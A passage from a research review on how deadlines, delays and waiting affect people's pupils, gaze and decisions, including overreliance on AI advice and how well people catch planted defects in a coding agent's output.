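Another reason to be careful with the pupil result is that Liu and colleagues averaged pupil size over each whole question. After a single brief demand, the pupil takes about a second to reach its peak and several more to return to its earlier size, so the average depends on when the recording stops.

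Suppose a reviewer's pupils widen steadily by 0.30 mm over the first eight seconds of a claim and then stay at that size. Over a 16-second claim, the average widening is 0.225 mm. If she finishes in 10 seconds, the average is only 0.18 mm, although she worked just as hard at each moment. If time pressure also made her pupils widen 25% more throughout, the average would be 0.225 mm again and would not show the effect.

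The opposite error can also occur, making hurrying seem to increase her effort. If her pupils widen by 0.30 mm at the start and shrink steadily to their earlier size over 16 seconds, the average widening is 0.15 mm over the full 16 seconds but 0.21 mm over the first ten. Without knowing how the response changed over time, nobody can tell which error, if either, affects a given study.

Hurried trials cause a second problem if they follow each other closely. More of the pupil's widening from one decision remains in the baseline for the next, so subtracting the baseline shrinks hurried responses more than unhurried ones. Overlap was probably a minor problem for Liu and colleagues' participants, who rated every question and could rest before the next one, but it would be much worse for someone working through a queue.

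One remedy is to compare equal stretches of time. *Workload assessment for mental arithmetic tasks using the task-evoked pupillary response* tested pupil size in successive 1.5-second windows and again found larger dilations for harder multiplications. But people in a hurry may reach the hard part of a task sooner, so the same second can fall at different stages of the work. Researchers can instead compare timed and untimed trials that happened to take equally long, but a claim that takes ten seconds without a deadline is probably easier than one that takes ten seconds with a deadline.

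### Deadlines and urgency

*Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans* (Murphy, Boonstra and Nieuwenhuis, 2016) dealt with these problems more thoroughly. Participants watched a cloud of moving dots and decided whether most were going left or right. In some blocks they could take as long as they liked, and in others they had 1.4 seconds. They won half a cent for a correct answer and lost half a cent for a wrong one, but lost five cents if they missed the deadline.

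In the first experiment, with 21 people, the deadline cut the median response time from 1.19 to 0.70 seconds and accuracy from 87% to 78%. People almost never missed the deadline, but their slower answers were less accurate, and Murphy and colleagues estimated that answers right at the deadline were no better than guesses. In the untimed blocks, accuracy fell much less as response time increased.

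They explain this by proposing that people gather evidence until they have enough to choose, and that a growing urgency signal lowers the amount they require as the deadline approaches. Recordings of brain activity supported this account. Under the deadline, people's brains showed more preparation to move both hands before the dots appeared, and on slower trials the difference in preparation between the two hands became smaller. People seemed to be getting ready to respond, whichever button they ended up pressing.

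In the second experiment, Murphy and colleagues measured the pupils of 23 people. The researchers left longer gaps between trials so that each response could fade before the next, gave no feedback after answers, and kept static dots on the screen to avoid sudden changes in light. They then modelled the pupil's response as the sum of a brief reaction to the dots, a brief reaction around the button press, and a sustained part in between. This let them examine the pupil's response during the decision, however long the decision took.

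Under the deadline, people's pupils were already larger before the dots appeared, by about 1.4 standard deviations of the individual differences (calculated from the reported test statistic). They also widened more during the decision, especially on the slowest trials. Without a deadline, the widening didn't depend on how long people took. In the best-fitting model, the input to the pupil was constant in the untimed blocks and rose steadily under the deadline.

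If a refund reviewer showed a similar effect, her pupils could widen as her deadline approached while she accepted weaker and weaker evidence that a claim was sound. Wide pupils would then be an unreliable sign of careful work. Mild pressure may be enough to cause this effect. In two other datasets with a 1.5-second limit and no explicit penalty for missing it, people's accuracy also fell to about chance by the deadline. But a judgement about dots takes around a second, and urgency may not build in the same way over a 90-second claim.

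Murphy and colleagues propose that a brain-wide increase in gain, the responsiveness of neurons, produces the urgency. They link this increase to the locus coeruleus, and a simulated neural network reproduced the main effects when they changed its gain. The simulation shows that the mechanism could work but doesn't establish that the brain uses it. Larger pupil responses don't always indicate urgency. *Pupil-linked phasic arousal predicts a reduction of choice bias* links them to less biased decisions, and its model tests suggest that changes in urgency are unlikely to explain the link.

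### Being watched or having something at stake

Because Murphy and colleagues' experiments included a five-cent fine, their deadline changed the stakes as well as the time. Pennanen and Oksama (2026), in *Pressure in the spotlight*, studied stakes on their own and compared their effect with that of being watched. Thirty students monitored four moving pointers and clicked a button whenever a pointer reached its target. They did this alone, with an experimenter filming them, and alone with a voucher at stake, in varying order. In the voucher condition, each student was told that a partner, who did not actually exist, would also lose out if the student failed to improve by 20%.

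| Measure | Alone | Watched | Voucher at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil size (camera pixels) | 1,016 | 1,046 | 1,061 |
| NASA-TLX | 59.9 | 60.3 | 61.6 |
| Anxiety questionnaire | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.4 |
| Task score | 126 | 124 | 128 |

Only the differences in pupil size were significant, with effect sizes of 0.41 for being watched and 0.58 for the voucher. People also divided their gaze between the pointers the same way in all three conditions. Every trial lasted one minute, so differences in trial length can't explain the larger pupils.

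Pennanen and Oksama then looked at the 15 people whose pupils had grown most under pressure. These people scored 109 on average when watched and 136 when alone, apparently because they clicked too early more often. This result is more a reason to run another experiment than a finding, because it comes from half of a small sample and the researchers looked for it after their planned tests had found nothing.

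The main result still matters for studies of time pressure because pupils can grow measurably when the task, the workload ratings and the performance all stay the same. If a manager stands behind a reviewer during a rush, a pupil measurement can't separate the effect of being watched from the effect of the deadline. Pennanen and Oksama's task had tight timing in every condition, and they suggest treating time pressure as a third type of pressure in future experiments.

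### Effort, arousal or anxiety?

Effort on the task can't fully explain these results. In Murphy and colleagues' experiment, pupils were larger before participants had anything to decide, and in Liu and colleagues' experiment, pupil size changed with stress but not with difficulty. Both findings suggest arousal. Anxiety is one cause of arousal, but the evidence for it is weaker because Pennanen and Oksama found no significant rise in anxiety ratings. Thirty people may be too few to detect a small rise. People offered a voucher may also have tried harder.

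An experiment with the refund reviewer could separate the explanations better by varying the clock, the shortage of time and the consequences one at a time:

- **The clock.** Some sessions have a countdown from 180 seconds, which she never needs, and others have a similar moving display with no deadline. Larger pupils with the countdown would suggest that the clock itself arouses her. The matching display is necessary because people glance at a timer, which changes both their gaze and the light reaching their eyes.
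- **The shortage.** The countdown starts at 70 seconds instead of 180, and each session mixes easy and hard claims. A general rise in arousal should enlarge her pupils even before a claim opens. Extra effort should show mainly during the claims, and more on hard ones.
- **The consequences.** The countdown stays at 70 seconds, but lateness now costs her money. Any further change can't come from having less time. It could still come from effort or anxiety, so she should also rate both.

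Van der Wel and van Steenbergen's idea of making people give up could also help to separate effort from anxiety. Researchers could give a reviewer a deadline that she couldn't meet, such as 15 seconds for a long claim. If her pupils shrank while her anxiety ratings stayed high, that would suggest they had been dilated by effort, whereas pupils that stayed large would suggest anxiety or arousal. Missed planted errors would help to confirm that she had given up.

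### Relying on AI advice

Time pressure also affects whether people accept what an AI system recommends. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, using logic puzzles in which people followed a list of rules to choose medicines for sick aliens. An AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. They measured overreliance as the share of second-best or wrong recommendations that people accepted.

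In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. When the advice came with the puzzle, overreliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, which wasn't a significant difference. People who had worked with a timer stayed fast after it was removed. Because the pressure carried over, comparing people with themselves, which is usually the safer design, may have hidden an effect here.

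Swaroop and colleagues therefore gave 316 new people either timers throughout or no timers. Accuracy in the table is an average score, with half marks for choosing the second-best medicine. Each cell shows the result without time pressure, then the result with it.

| AI advice | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 → 44 | 0.66 → 0.51 | – |
| Shown with the puzzle | 76 → 41 | 0.77 → 0.74 | 41% → 59% |
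| Shown after the person's own answer | 79 → 55 | 0.79 → 0.76 | 36% → 44% |

The rise from 41% to 59% was significant (p = 0.008). Yet people who received the AI system's advice lost only three points of accuracy, while people without it lost fifteen, because the system was right often enough to offset most of the effect of hurrying. A manager who looked only at average accuracy would miss that the reviewers had become much worse at catching the system's errors. Some of the rise may be coincidence, however, since hurried people make more mistakes of their own and will sometimes choose the same wrong medicine as the system.

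Time pressure sometimes reduces reliance on AI. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw the advice. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the advice less. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on decision support in emergency medicine, also cites evidence that people accept AI recommendations more readily when they have more time.

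Anchoring could explain why these findings differ. People tend to start from one answer and adjust it, and Swaroop and colleagues note that people may stop adjusting sooner when hurried. Hurried people would then stay closer to whichever answer came first, the AI system's or their own. The refund reviewer sees the system's draft before she has formed a view, so she is in the riskier position.

A more recent experiment with professionals fits this explanation. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts did this alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate in front of them. They had limited time for half of the images. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance as

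$$\text{reliance} = \frac{|F-I|}{|F-A|+|F-I|}$$

where $I$ is the expert's initial estimate, $A$ is the system's and $F$ is the expert's final one. An expert who first says 40%, sees the system's 60% and settles on 50% scores 0.5. The experts relied on the system significantly more when their time was limited.

On this measure, less consistent estimates can look like greater reliance on the system. An expert who ignores the system but happens to say 45% the second time still scores 0.25. Time pressure could well make estimates less consistent. However, Rosbach and colleagues also estimated how much weight experts gave the system's estimate and their own in their final answers. The weight on the system's estimate rose under time pressure but stayed slightly below the weight on the experts' own.

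In about 7% of cases, a wrong AI estimate led experts to abandon a correct initial answer. This didn't happen more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger. With only 28 experts and 20 images, a modest change in such a rare event would be hard to detect. More experienced experts relied on the system less, as did those more confident in their unaided estimates.

Higher stakes may make people rely more on AI advice even when time isn't short. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake took longer to decide. They also tended to follow wrong advice more often, but that difference wasn't significant. More time may therefore help a reviewer less if she also fears being blamed for overruling the system.

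Showing the advice later is another option. In an exploratory analysis of Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, the half of participants who overrelied most scored about 55% on hard puzzles under time pressure when the advice came with the puzzle, and 70% when they had to answer first. But under time pressure, answering first took people 14 seconds longer per puzzle on average. For a reviewer who already has too little time to check 45 claims an hour, an extra 14 seconds on each would add more than ten minutes of work per hour.

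## How do the measures respond to delay?

A delay makes a reviewer wait before she can continue, whereas a deadline limits how long she can work on something. Delays vary enormously in length, as spaceflight shows. According to *On-Orbit Operations Simulator for Workload Measurement during Telerobotic Training* (Freer, Guo and colleagues, 2020), people on the ground who move a robotic arm on the International Space Station would see the result about 0.6 to 1.0 seconds later. The paper puts the delay at 3 to 10 seconds for the Moon and 20 minutes for Mars.

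People who work with AI systems meet delays in three similar ranges:

- Fractions of a second matter in direct control, where a person steers something and watches it respond, such as a robot or a cursor.
- Seconds are typical of dialogue, where a person needs an answer before taking the next step. The refund reviewer waits this long for an order record.
- Minutes are typical when an AI agent works alone. The developer who sends back a code change can do something else until the agent finishes.

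The boundaries are rough, because a one-second delay is long for someone steering a robot and short for someone waiting for an answer.

### Steering a robotic arm

Freer and colleagues tested delay and time pressure in the same task, which falls in the range of direct control. Ten novices used a game controller to operate a simulated Canadarm2, the International Space Station's robotic arm. They had to grasp a new research module, carry it past three obstacles and dock it, while watching the arm through four cameras. Some runs delayed every command by 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds, some had a four-minute time limit, and some had both.

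| Measure | Runs with delay | Runs with time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Time to grasp the module | No significant change (p = 0.73) | Shorter (p = 0.016) |
| Time from grasping to docking | No significant change (p = 0.16) | Shorter (p < 0.001) |
| Collisions | More (p = 0.016) | No significant change (p = 0.29) |
| Final score | No significant change (p = 0.18) | No significant change (p = 0.29) |

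Time pressure made people faster, while delay made them collide with things, probably because it made them overshoot. If the arm moves at 20 centimetres a second and the operator releases the joystick when the arm reaches the module, a 1.5-second delay carries it another 30 centimetres. She can avoid this by making a short move, waiting to see the result and then moving again, but 20 such moves add 30 seconds of waiting. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions another remedy, a predictive display that shows where the robot is about to be.

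The evidence for both effects is weaker than the table suggests. Freer and colleagues tested ten performance measures, so some could appear to change by chance. The result for collisions doesn't meet the p-value threshold of 0.005 that a strict correction for ten tests would require. The result for docking time does, but the program stopped the hurried runs at four minutes, and the slowest participant averaged 351 seconds. If the analysis left out unfinished runs or counted them as four minutes long, the average docking time would fall even if nobody hurried. The shorter grasping times are better evidence of hurrying, because people presumably grasped the module well before the limit in most runs.

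Freer and colleagues also recorded brain activity with electrodes on the scalp. They expected the power of beta waves, a band of fairly fast brain rhythms, to rise with workload, as it had in an earlier study of remote control. But beta power was lower in runs that combined time pressure with a half-second delay than in runs with neither. The order of the runs could explain this, because beta power fell as people learned the task and the combined runs always came in the last part of the experiment.

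A second measure compared overall brain activity with that in the easiest runs. It tended to rise when the researchers added delay or time pressure, but not significantly. It was significantly lower in runs with delays of 1.0 or 1.5 seconds than in runs that combined a shorter delay with time pressure. Freer and colleagues suggest that some people may have disengaged because the longer delays made the task too hard. This would resemble the way pupils shrink when people try to remember too many digits. But only half of the long-delay runs had a time limit, so the two groups of runs differed in more than the length of the delay.

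### Different traces in the eyes

Freer and colleagues' participants wore eye trackers, but the 2020 analysis concentrated on brain activity. Guo and colleagues (2022) analysed eye-tracking data, possibly from the same people, in *Eye-Tracking for Performance Evaluation and Workload Estimation in Space Telerobotic Training*. According to He and colleagues' summary of the results, time pressure lengthened the longest fixations and increased pupil activity, while latency shortened the average fixation and made saccades more frequent.

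The two effects of latency are probably close to a single effect, because shorter fixations leave room for more saccades. The two conditions still differ clearly, most plausibly because people did different things. A hurried operator keeps moving the arm, while an operator with a delay moves it, waits, and checks several camera views to find out where it went.

This could change the average fixation duration. For example, suppose an operator's fixations last 400 milliseconds while she guides the arm and 200 milliseconds while she checks the cameras. For simplicity, suppose also that saccades take no time.

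| | Guiding the arm | Checking cameras | Fixations per minute | Average fixation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 48 seconds | 12 seconds | 120 long + 60 short = 180 | 333 ms |
| Delay | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 75 long + 150 short = 225 | 267 ms |

Her average fixation is 20% shorter with the delay, and she makes 25% more saccades, although neither guiding nor checking has become harder. A change in how she divides her time could explain this. Researchers could test that explanation by using the controller's log to separate the time she spends moving the arm from the time she spends waiting. If her fixations are shorter with a delay even while she is moving the arm, the change in how she divides her time can't be the whole explanation. She may, for example, have more to look at in every phase of the task.

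The effect of time pressure on the longest fixation needs a different explanation, because a single moment can produce it. The operator might stare at the gripper during the final approach, when she has no time for a second attempt. The length of the run probably doesn't explain the result, because shorter, hurried runs contain fewer fixations and so fewer chances of an unusually long one, which should have reduced the maximum. However, a maximum is very sensitive to recording errors. If the software misses one small saccade between two 500-millisecond fixations, it records them as a single fixation of one second.

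The increase in pupil activity under time pressure fits the deadline experiment by Murphy and colleagues, in which people's pupils widened as they ran out of time. Either result could be caused by effort, arousal or both. A delay can also be arousing, particularly if it causes a collision, so a pupil measure alone would be a poor way to tell delay from time pressure.

These traces may not carry over to other kinds of work. In Wals and Wichary's website task, time pressure made viewing more ambient, with shorter fixations relative to the length of saccades. That is closer to the effect of latency in the robot task than to the effect of time pressure there. A hurried website visitor has to search the whole page, while a robot operator has to keep watching one moving arm. So if the refund reviewer's fixations suddenly get shorter, that alone doesn't show that her system has slowed down.

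The eye measures in Guo and colleagues' study correlated with people's task scores, according to He and colleagues. This is encouraging, but what the correlation means depends on how the task was scored. In Freer and colleagues' version of the simulator, people began with 300 points, lost 10 for every ten seconds and 100 for every collision, and gained points for precision. One participant's final scores averaged 15 and another's averaged 960. With differences that large, an eye measure could correlate with scores because skilled operators look at the task differently from unskilled ones, yet it might still fail to show when one operator was having a bad run. To find out whether it can show this, researchers need to compare each person's good and bad runs.

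### Unexpected delays

Very short delays can affect people who don't remember noticing them. In *Delays in Human-Computer Interaction and Their Effects on Brain Activity*, Kohrs, Angenstein and Brechmann (2016) asked people in a brain scanner to press one button when a tone rose in pitch and another when it fell. A tick normally appeared on the screen as soon as they pressed the correct button.

In the first experiment, 21 people received the feedback immediately on 85% of trials. The other 15% were split equally between delays of 200, 400 and 600 milliseconds. Delays of 400 and 600 milliseconds increased activity in a network of brain regions that help to control attention and action, but the 200-millisecond delay had no detectable effect. In a separate test, the shortest delay these people could notice averaged 327 milliseconds.

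Five of the 21 participants said after the scan that they hadn't perceived any delays, but their brains had responded in much the same way as the others'. Whether they never noticed the delays or noticed and then forgot them, a questionnaire at the end of the session would have missed the effect. Delays could similarly affect a reviewer who says that her system ran smoothly all day.

Kohrs and colleagues then made delays common. In the second experiment, half of the ticks came 300 to 700 milliseconds late, and the 19 participants showed no significant difference in brain activity between late and immediate ticks. The third experiment, with 17 people, kept these frequent delays but also left out the tick on 10% of trials, and late ticks again increased brain activity. Kohrs and colleagues conclude that people adapt to regular delays unless the system sometimes fails to respond at all. If it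 sometimes fails, a person who is waiting can't tell whether the response is late or will never come.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Each experiment used different people, and a significant effect in one group but not in another is weaker evidence than a direct test of the difference between the groups. The researchers also warned participants in the third experiment that technical problems might cause missing feedback, to stop them from abandoning the session, and the warning could have made them more watchful. But the conclusion is plausible, and it matters for reviewers. If order records usually load after half a second but fail to load one time in ten, a reviewer may start to wonder about every half-second pause, including the nine in ten that end normally. She would have less reason to wonder if the system reported each failure promptly.

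Reviewers can't work inside a brain scanner, so a simpler way to detect the same reaction would be useful. One of the regions that responded is close to the anterior cingulate cortex, which most researchers think is involved in widening the pupil during effort. An unexpected delay might therefore briefly widen a reviewer's pupils, although Kohrs and colleagues didn't measure pupil size. They cite earlier experiments in which delays increased skin conductance.

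### Keeping pace with a slow assistant

Delays of a few seconds can slow people down even after the wait is over. In *Impact of delayed response on wearable cognitive assistance*, Olguín Muñoz, Klatzky and colleagues (2021) tested 40 students with an assistant that guided them through adding and removing Lego bricks. A camera recorded the board, and the software displayed the next instruction when it recognised that a student had completed a step. The researchers secretly held back some instructions for 0.6 to 3.0 seconds, and each delay stayed the same for 4, 8 or 12 steps before changing. These delays begin in the first range and extend into the second, but the work resembles dialogue at every delay, because people had to wait for an instruction before they could act.

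The researchers timed each step from the moment the instruction appeared, so the times excluded the imposed wait. Students still took longer on steps with longer delays, and the effect grew when the delay lasted for more steps. Students sped up over a block of steps when delays were short, but stayed slow with the longest delays. They made no errors in any condition.

The slowdown also continued after a long delay ended. Students who had just worked with a long delay were slower over the next four steps than those who had just worked with a short one, even if the new block had no delay. The difference was significant for three of the four new delays the researchers examined. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who had worked under time pressure stayed fast after the timer disappeared. In both cases, people seem to have adopted a pace and kept it for a while.

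A delay can take up considerably more of a reviewer's time than the wait itself. Suppose each order record takes three seconds to load, and the slow system also makes her take two seconds longer over each claim. At 45 claims an hour, she loses 3.75 minutes of each hour, of which 2.25 are spent waiting. A system log that recorded only loading times would miss 40% of the lost time.

Olguín Muñoz and colleagues also recorded heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity, and found no effect of delay on any of them. They had considered three explanations for the slowdown:

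- Delay could disrupt people's plans, so that they have to think about steps they would otherwise do almost automatically.
- It could upset people, which should raise their heart rate or skin conductance.
- It could use up their self-control, which should make them respond too early, make mistakes or give up.

The students showed no signs of arousal and didn't make mistakes, so the researchers favour the first explanation. But they reached it mainly by ruling out the other two, and the sensors may have missed a small emotional effect. The slowdown also correlated with neuroticism, which earlier research had linked to intolerance of waiting. That correlation is easier to explain if emotion played some part. Asking the students to rate their frustration after each block would have helped to test this.

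The students may also have looked away or let their attention drift while they waited, and needed a moment to resume when the instruction appeared. This is a simpler explanation, and an eye tracker could test it. If a student was looking away from the screen when the instruction arrived, the time she took to look back would account for some of the lost time. If she was already looking at the screen but still began more slowly, a disrupted plan or a slower pace would be a better explanation.

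Olguín Muñoz and colleagues found no skin-conductance effect in the Lego task, which seems to conflict with the earlier experiments that Kohrs and colleagues cite. Predictable delays and averaged signals may explain the difference. Each delay repeated for at least four steps, so the students could expect it after the first one or two. The researchers also averaged the signal over whole blocks or groups of four steps, so a brief reaction to the first unexpected delay could easily have disappeared. Researchers who want to detect surprise need to examine the first few seconds after a delay changes.

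Delays can easily distort a physiological measure such as the students' wrist movement. Olguín Muñoz and colleagues divided the total movement in each block by the block's duration and found less movement per second with longer delays. They took this as further evidence that people slowed down. But the duration includes the imposed waits, when the students had nothing to do, so the measure would have fallen even if nobody had changed their pace. For example, if a student makes the same movements in a five-second step and then sits still for a three-second wait, her movement per second falls by 37.5%. Blinks or mouse movements per minute would have the same problem in a study of reviewers, so it is better to calculate them separately for working and waiting.

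### Waiting for an agent

The longest delay in the experiments by Freer, Kohrs, Olguín Muñoz and their colleagues was three seconds. When an agent takes four minutes to rework a code change, the developer waits 80 times as long. It would be unwise to extrapolate from the experiments to her pupils, eye movements or heart rate during that wait, because she can answer messages, review another change or leave her desk, whereas she will usually keep watching the screen for three seconds.

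He and colleagues' own experiment is a partial stand-in because it examined people handing part of a task to a machine and watching. Sixteen people in virtual reality moved rocks with a robotic arm. They steered the arm with a joystick in one condition. In the other, they looked at a rock or a destination, pressed a button to confirm it, and let the robot carry out the movement. In some runs they also had to respond to sounds, much as an astronaut has to monitor other equipment.

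| Measure | Joystick | Robot carries out the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Time per rock (seconds) | 47.7 | 18.4 |
| Gaze shifts between main areas, per minute | 50.0 | 27.7 |
| Raw NASA-TLX | 32.5 | 18.3 |

These averages work out to about 40 gaze shifts between areas per rock with the joystick and about nine when the robot did the moving. By contrast, Guo and colleagues found that latency made saccades more frequent. The two studies counted different things, since a saccade within one area isn't a shift between areas. The contrast still makes sense, because an operator whose commands arrive late has to keep checking and correcting the arm, while one who has handed over the whole movement has less reason to look around.

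Fewer gaze shifts and lower workload ratings don't necessarily mean better supervision. When the task required precise placement, people placed the rocks more accurately with the joystick. He and colleagues also found no difference in how quickly or accurately people responded to the sounds, even though their workload ratings were 44% lower when the robot did the moving. The sounds slowed people down proportionally more when they used the joystick, so they may have kept up the monitoring task at the expense of the main task. A researcher who measured only the responses to the sounds, as a side task, would have concluded that letting the robot do the moving freed no capacity.

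Supervising the robot in this experiment still differs in important ways from waiting for a coding agent. Each rock took only 18 seconds, including the time people spent choosing and confirming, and the robot's movements were visible and easy to understand. A coding agent works for longer, and much of what it does is hard to follow. The experiment also compared supervision with manual control rather than short waits with long ones, so it can't show how an extra minute of waiting affects a supervisor.

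Low readings during a long wait could also be a bad sign. Becker, Nilsson and Cowley (2022) note in *Electroencephalography (EEG), electromyography (EMG) and eye-tracking for astronaut training and space exploration* that researchers have linked both very low and very high workload to a loss of situation awareness. The developer could be relaxed after a four-minute wait but no longer remember why she sent the change back.

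Any measure averaged over the whole four-minute wait would mostly reflect what the developer chose to do, such as opening a white web page or fetching coffee. Researchers could learn more from her return to the change, by measuring how long she takes to notice that the agent has finished, how much of the original request she rereads, and whether she finds planted errors as reliably as she does without a wait.

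An experiment could use waits of 3 seconds, 30 seconds and 4 minutes for code changes of similar difficulty. The developer would stay on the same change during half the waits and review a different one during the rest, which would separate the effect of time passing from the effect of switching tasks. Some sessions would display an accurate countdown to test whether predictable waits are easier, as Kohrs and colleagues' results suggest for much shorter delays. Showing a neutral screen for a few seconds before each result would give a usable pupil baseline.

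If the main burden of waiting is keeping a half-finished judgement in memory, a reviewer's pupils should stay larger early in a wait that interrupts a review than early in one that follows a completed review. They should shrink once she stops holding the judgement in memory, and she should then have to reread more when the agent finishes. If they shrink at once and she resumes without rereading, she has either rested without losing track of the change or stopped checking it properly. If she has stopped checking properly, she should miss more of the planted errors.

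## What have experiments on people reviewing AI output found?

Several recent experiments recorded gaze, bodily signals or reaction times while people checked code or worked on it with an AI assistant. One experiment also planted silent defects and counted how many of them people fixed, so it can show which measures are associated with good reviewing.

### Silent defects in an agent's code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to build six short Python features with a coding agent. Most described themselves as intermediate programmers. They wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded their heart and breathing. Each feature went as follows:

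1. The participant read the requirements and asked the agent to write the code.
2. The agent changed the file directly.
3. The participant ran a set of automatic checks, which the code had to pass. The instructions warned that these covered only basic functionality.
4. The participant could also read the code, run it on examples of their own or question the agent.
5. When satisfied, the participant handed in the feature, then rated their confidence in it and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, both from 1 to 5.

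The agent's first version was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two it contained a silent defect that passed the checks. Participants fixed the defect in 28 (39%) of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results.

| Feature | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
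| Class conflicts | Merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 |
| Attendance | Drops members from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first listed status instead of its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 |
| Waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 |
| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 |
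| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 |

To find the billing defect, the participant had to test a refund or notice the mistake in the code. If a member pays $40 and gets a $40 refund, the total should be zero, but the faulty code gives $40. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, and testing a cancelled charge, though sensible, wouldn't.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each review got:

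| Outcome | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 reviews, so a manager who looked only for signs of activity would have accepted nearly all of them. The count is approximate because it depends partly on how the researchers classified people's messages to the agent, and two of the researchers agreed on only 75% of a sample.

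Participants who knew Python better fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, perhaps because delegating to agents every day may make someone good at getting work out of them without making them better at finding the agents' mistakes.

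### Confidence in missed defects

Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 reviews that left the defect in place (79%). If a manager asked for a second review only when confidence was 3 or lower, just nine of the 43 faulty features would get one.

Average confidence was slightly higher when people had fixed the defect (4.30 against 4.12 in the first three tasks, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the last three), but these differences are too small to be of much use. Confidence hardly fell after the first three tasks, when participants saw their results and most learned that they had handed in faulty code.

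Ratings of thoroughness were more informative. They averaged 4.14 for fixed defects and 3.49 for the others. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect but not the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. The ratings were less useful for comparing people, because those who generally rated themselves as more thorough didn't necessarily spend longer or run more tests.

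Hindsight could explain part of this result. Participants rated their thoroughness at the end, when those who had found and fixed a bug had good reason to think they had checked carefully. Asking for the rating before participants know whether there is a bug would be a fairer test, but it might also prompt them to look again.

### Time and pauses

Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on silent-defect tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. They also typed for a smaller part of that time. Periods without typing made up 62% of the successful reviews and 43% of the unsuccessful ones. Multiplying the averages gives a rough idea of where the extra time went:

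| | Fixed | Not fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes without typing | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| Minutes typing | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| **Total** | **10.8** | **5.8** |

People were not typing for about four of the five extra minutes. Dissanayake and colleagues plausibly suggest that people may have been reading the code, going back to the requirements or thinking about unusual cases.

However, these totals include everything after a person noticed the defect, when she had to work out a correction, make it herself or get the agent to make it, and test the result. If that took four minutes, she would have spent only one minute longer than the others looking for the defect. Researchers could separate searching from correcting by measuring time and pauses only until she first recognises the problem, and comparing them with the same stretch of time in reviews where nobody recognised it.

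Review time was also a poor guide to the share of defects people caught across tasks. People spent 8.7 minutes on class conflicts and caught one defect in twelve, but spent 6.1 minutes on billing and caught nine in twelve. A review may take longer only because the code is confusing.

Heart and breathing measures didn't differ reliably between fixed and unfixed defects, or between correct, silently faulty and visibly faulty code. The researchers averaged these measures over each task, which could have hidden brief reactions. Physiological arousal also declined slowly over the session, probably because people got used to the laboratory. If a watch shows that a reviewer is calmer after an hour, the reviewer might likewise have got used to the setting.

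### When people and averages disagree

Whether reviewers' eyes were steadier when they succeeded depended on the comparison. When Dissanayake and colleagues pooled all the silent-defect tasks, people averaged 147 fixations a minute when they fixed the defect and 167 when they didn't. But the 16 people who fixed one defect and not the other made about seven more fixations a minute on the task where they succeeded. Both differences were statistically significant.

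This can happen because pooling mixes comparisons between reviewers with comparisons between the same reviewer's good and bad reviews. Some reviewers catch more defects than others and also move their eyes differently. Suppose two refund reviewers, Anna and Beth, each check four claims that contain errors. Anna catches three errors and Beth catches one.

| | Fixations per minute, error caught | Fixations per minute, error missed |
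|---|---|---|
| Anna | 145 (3 claims) | 135 (1 claim) |
| Beth | 185 (1 claim) | 175 (3 claims) |
| **Average over all claims** | **155** | **165** |

Each woman makes ten more fixations a minute when she catches an error. But the overall average is ten lower for caught errors, because Anna catches most of them and her eyes move less often whatever she is doing.

The real data had a similar imbalance. The reported totals imply that six people fixed both of their silent defects and 14 fixed none. Those six supplied 12 of the 28 successes, and the 14 supplied 27 of the 43 failures. The pooled comparison was therefore largely between these two groups, who may have differed in programming skill, reading habits or how well the glasses tracked their eyes.

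The right comparison depends on the purpose. An employer choosing between Anna and Beth would want to compare people, although a test with planted errors would be far better for this than an eye tracker. Software that warns Beth when she is reviewing badly needs the within-person difference. If its designers used the pooled averages, they would treat a fall in her fixation rate as a good sign, when in this example it is a bad one.

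The within-person result is also uncertain. After the researchers adjusted for time on task, the round and the position of the task, more fixations were still associated with 1.67 times the odds of fixing a defect. But the 95% credible interval ran from 0.87 to 3.22, which includes 1, the value for no association. Saccade rate and saccade length had also differed in the pooled data, but they did not differ clearly within the 16 people.

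### Do visible failures make people more careful?

Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 51% in the second. They did extra checking about equally often in both rounds but recognised the defect far more often in the second. Practice may have helped, and seeing their results between rounds may have too, since one participant said the results had made him suspect a trap. Few reviewers get feedback like this at work, because they don't hear about the defects they missed until something breaks.

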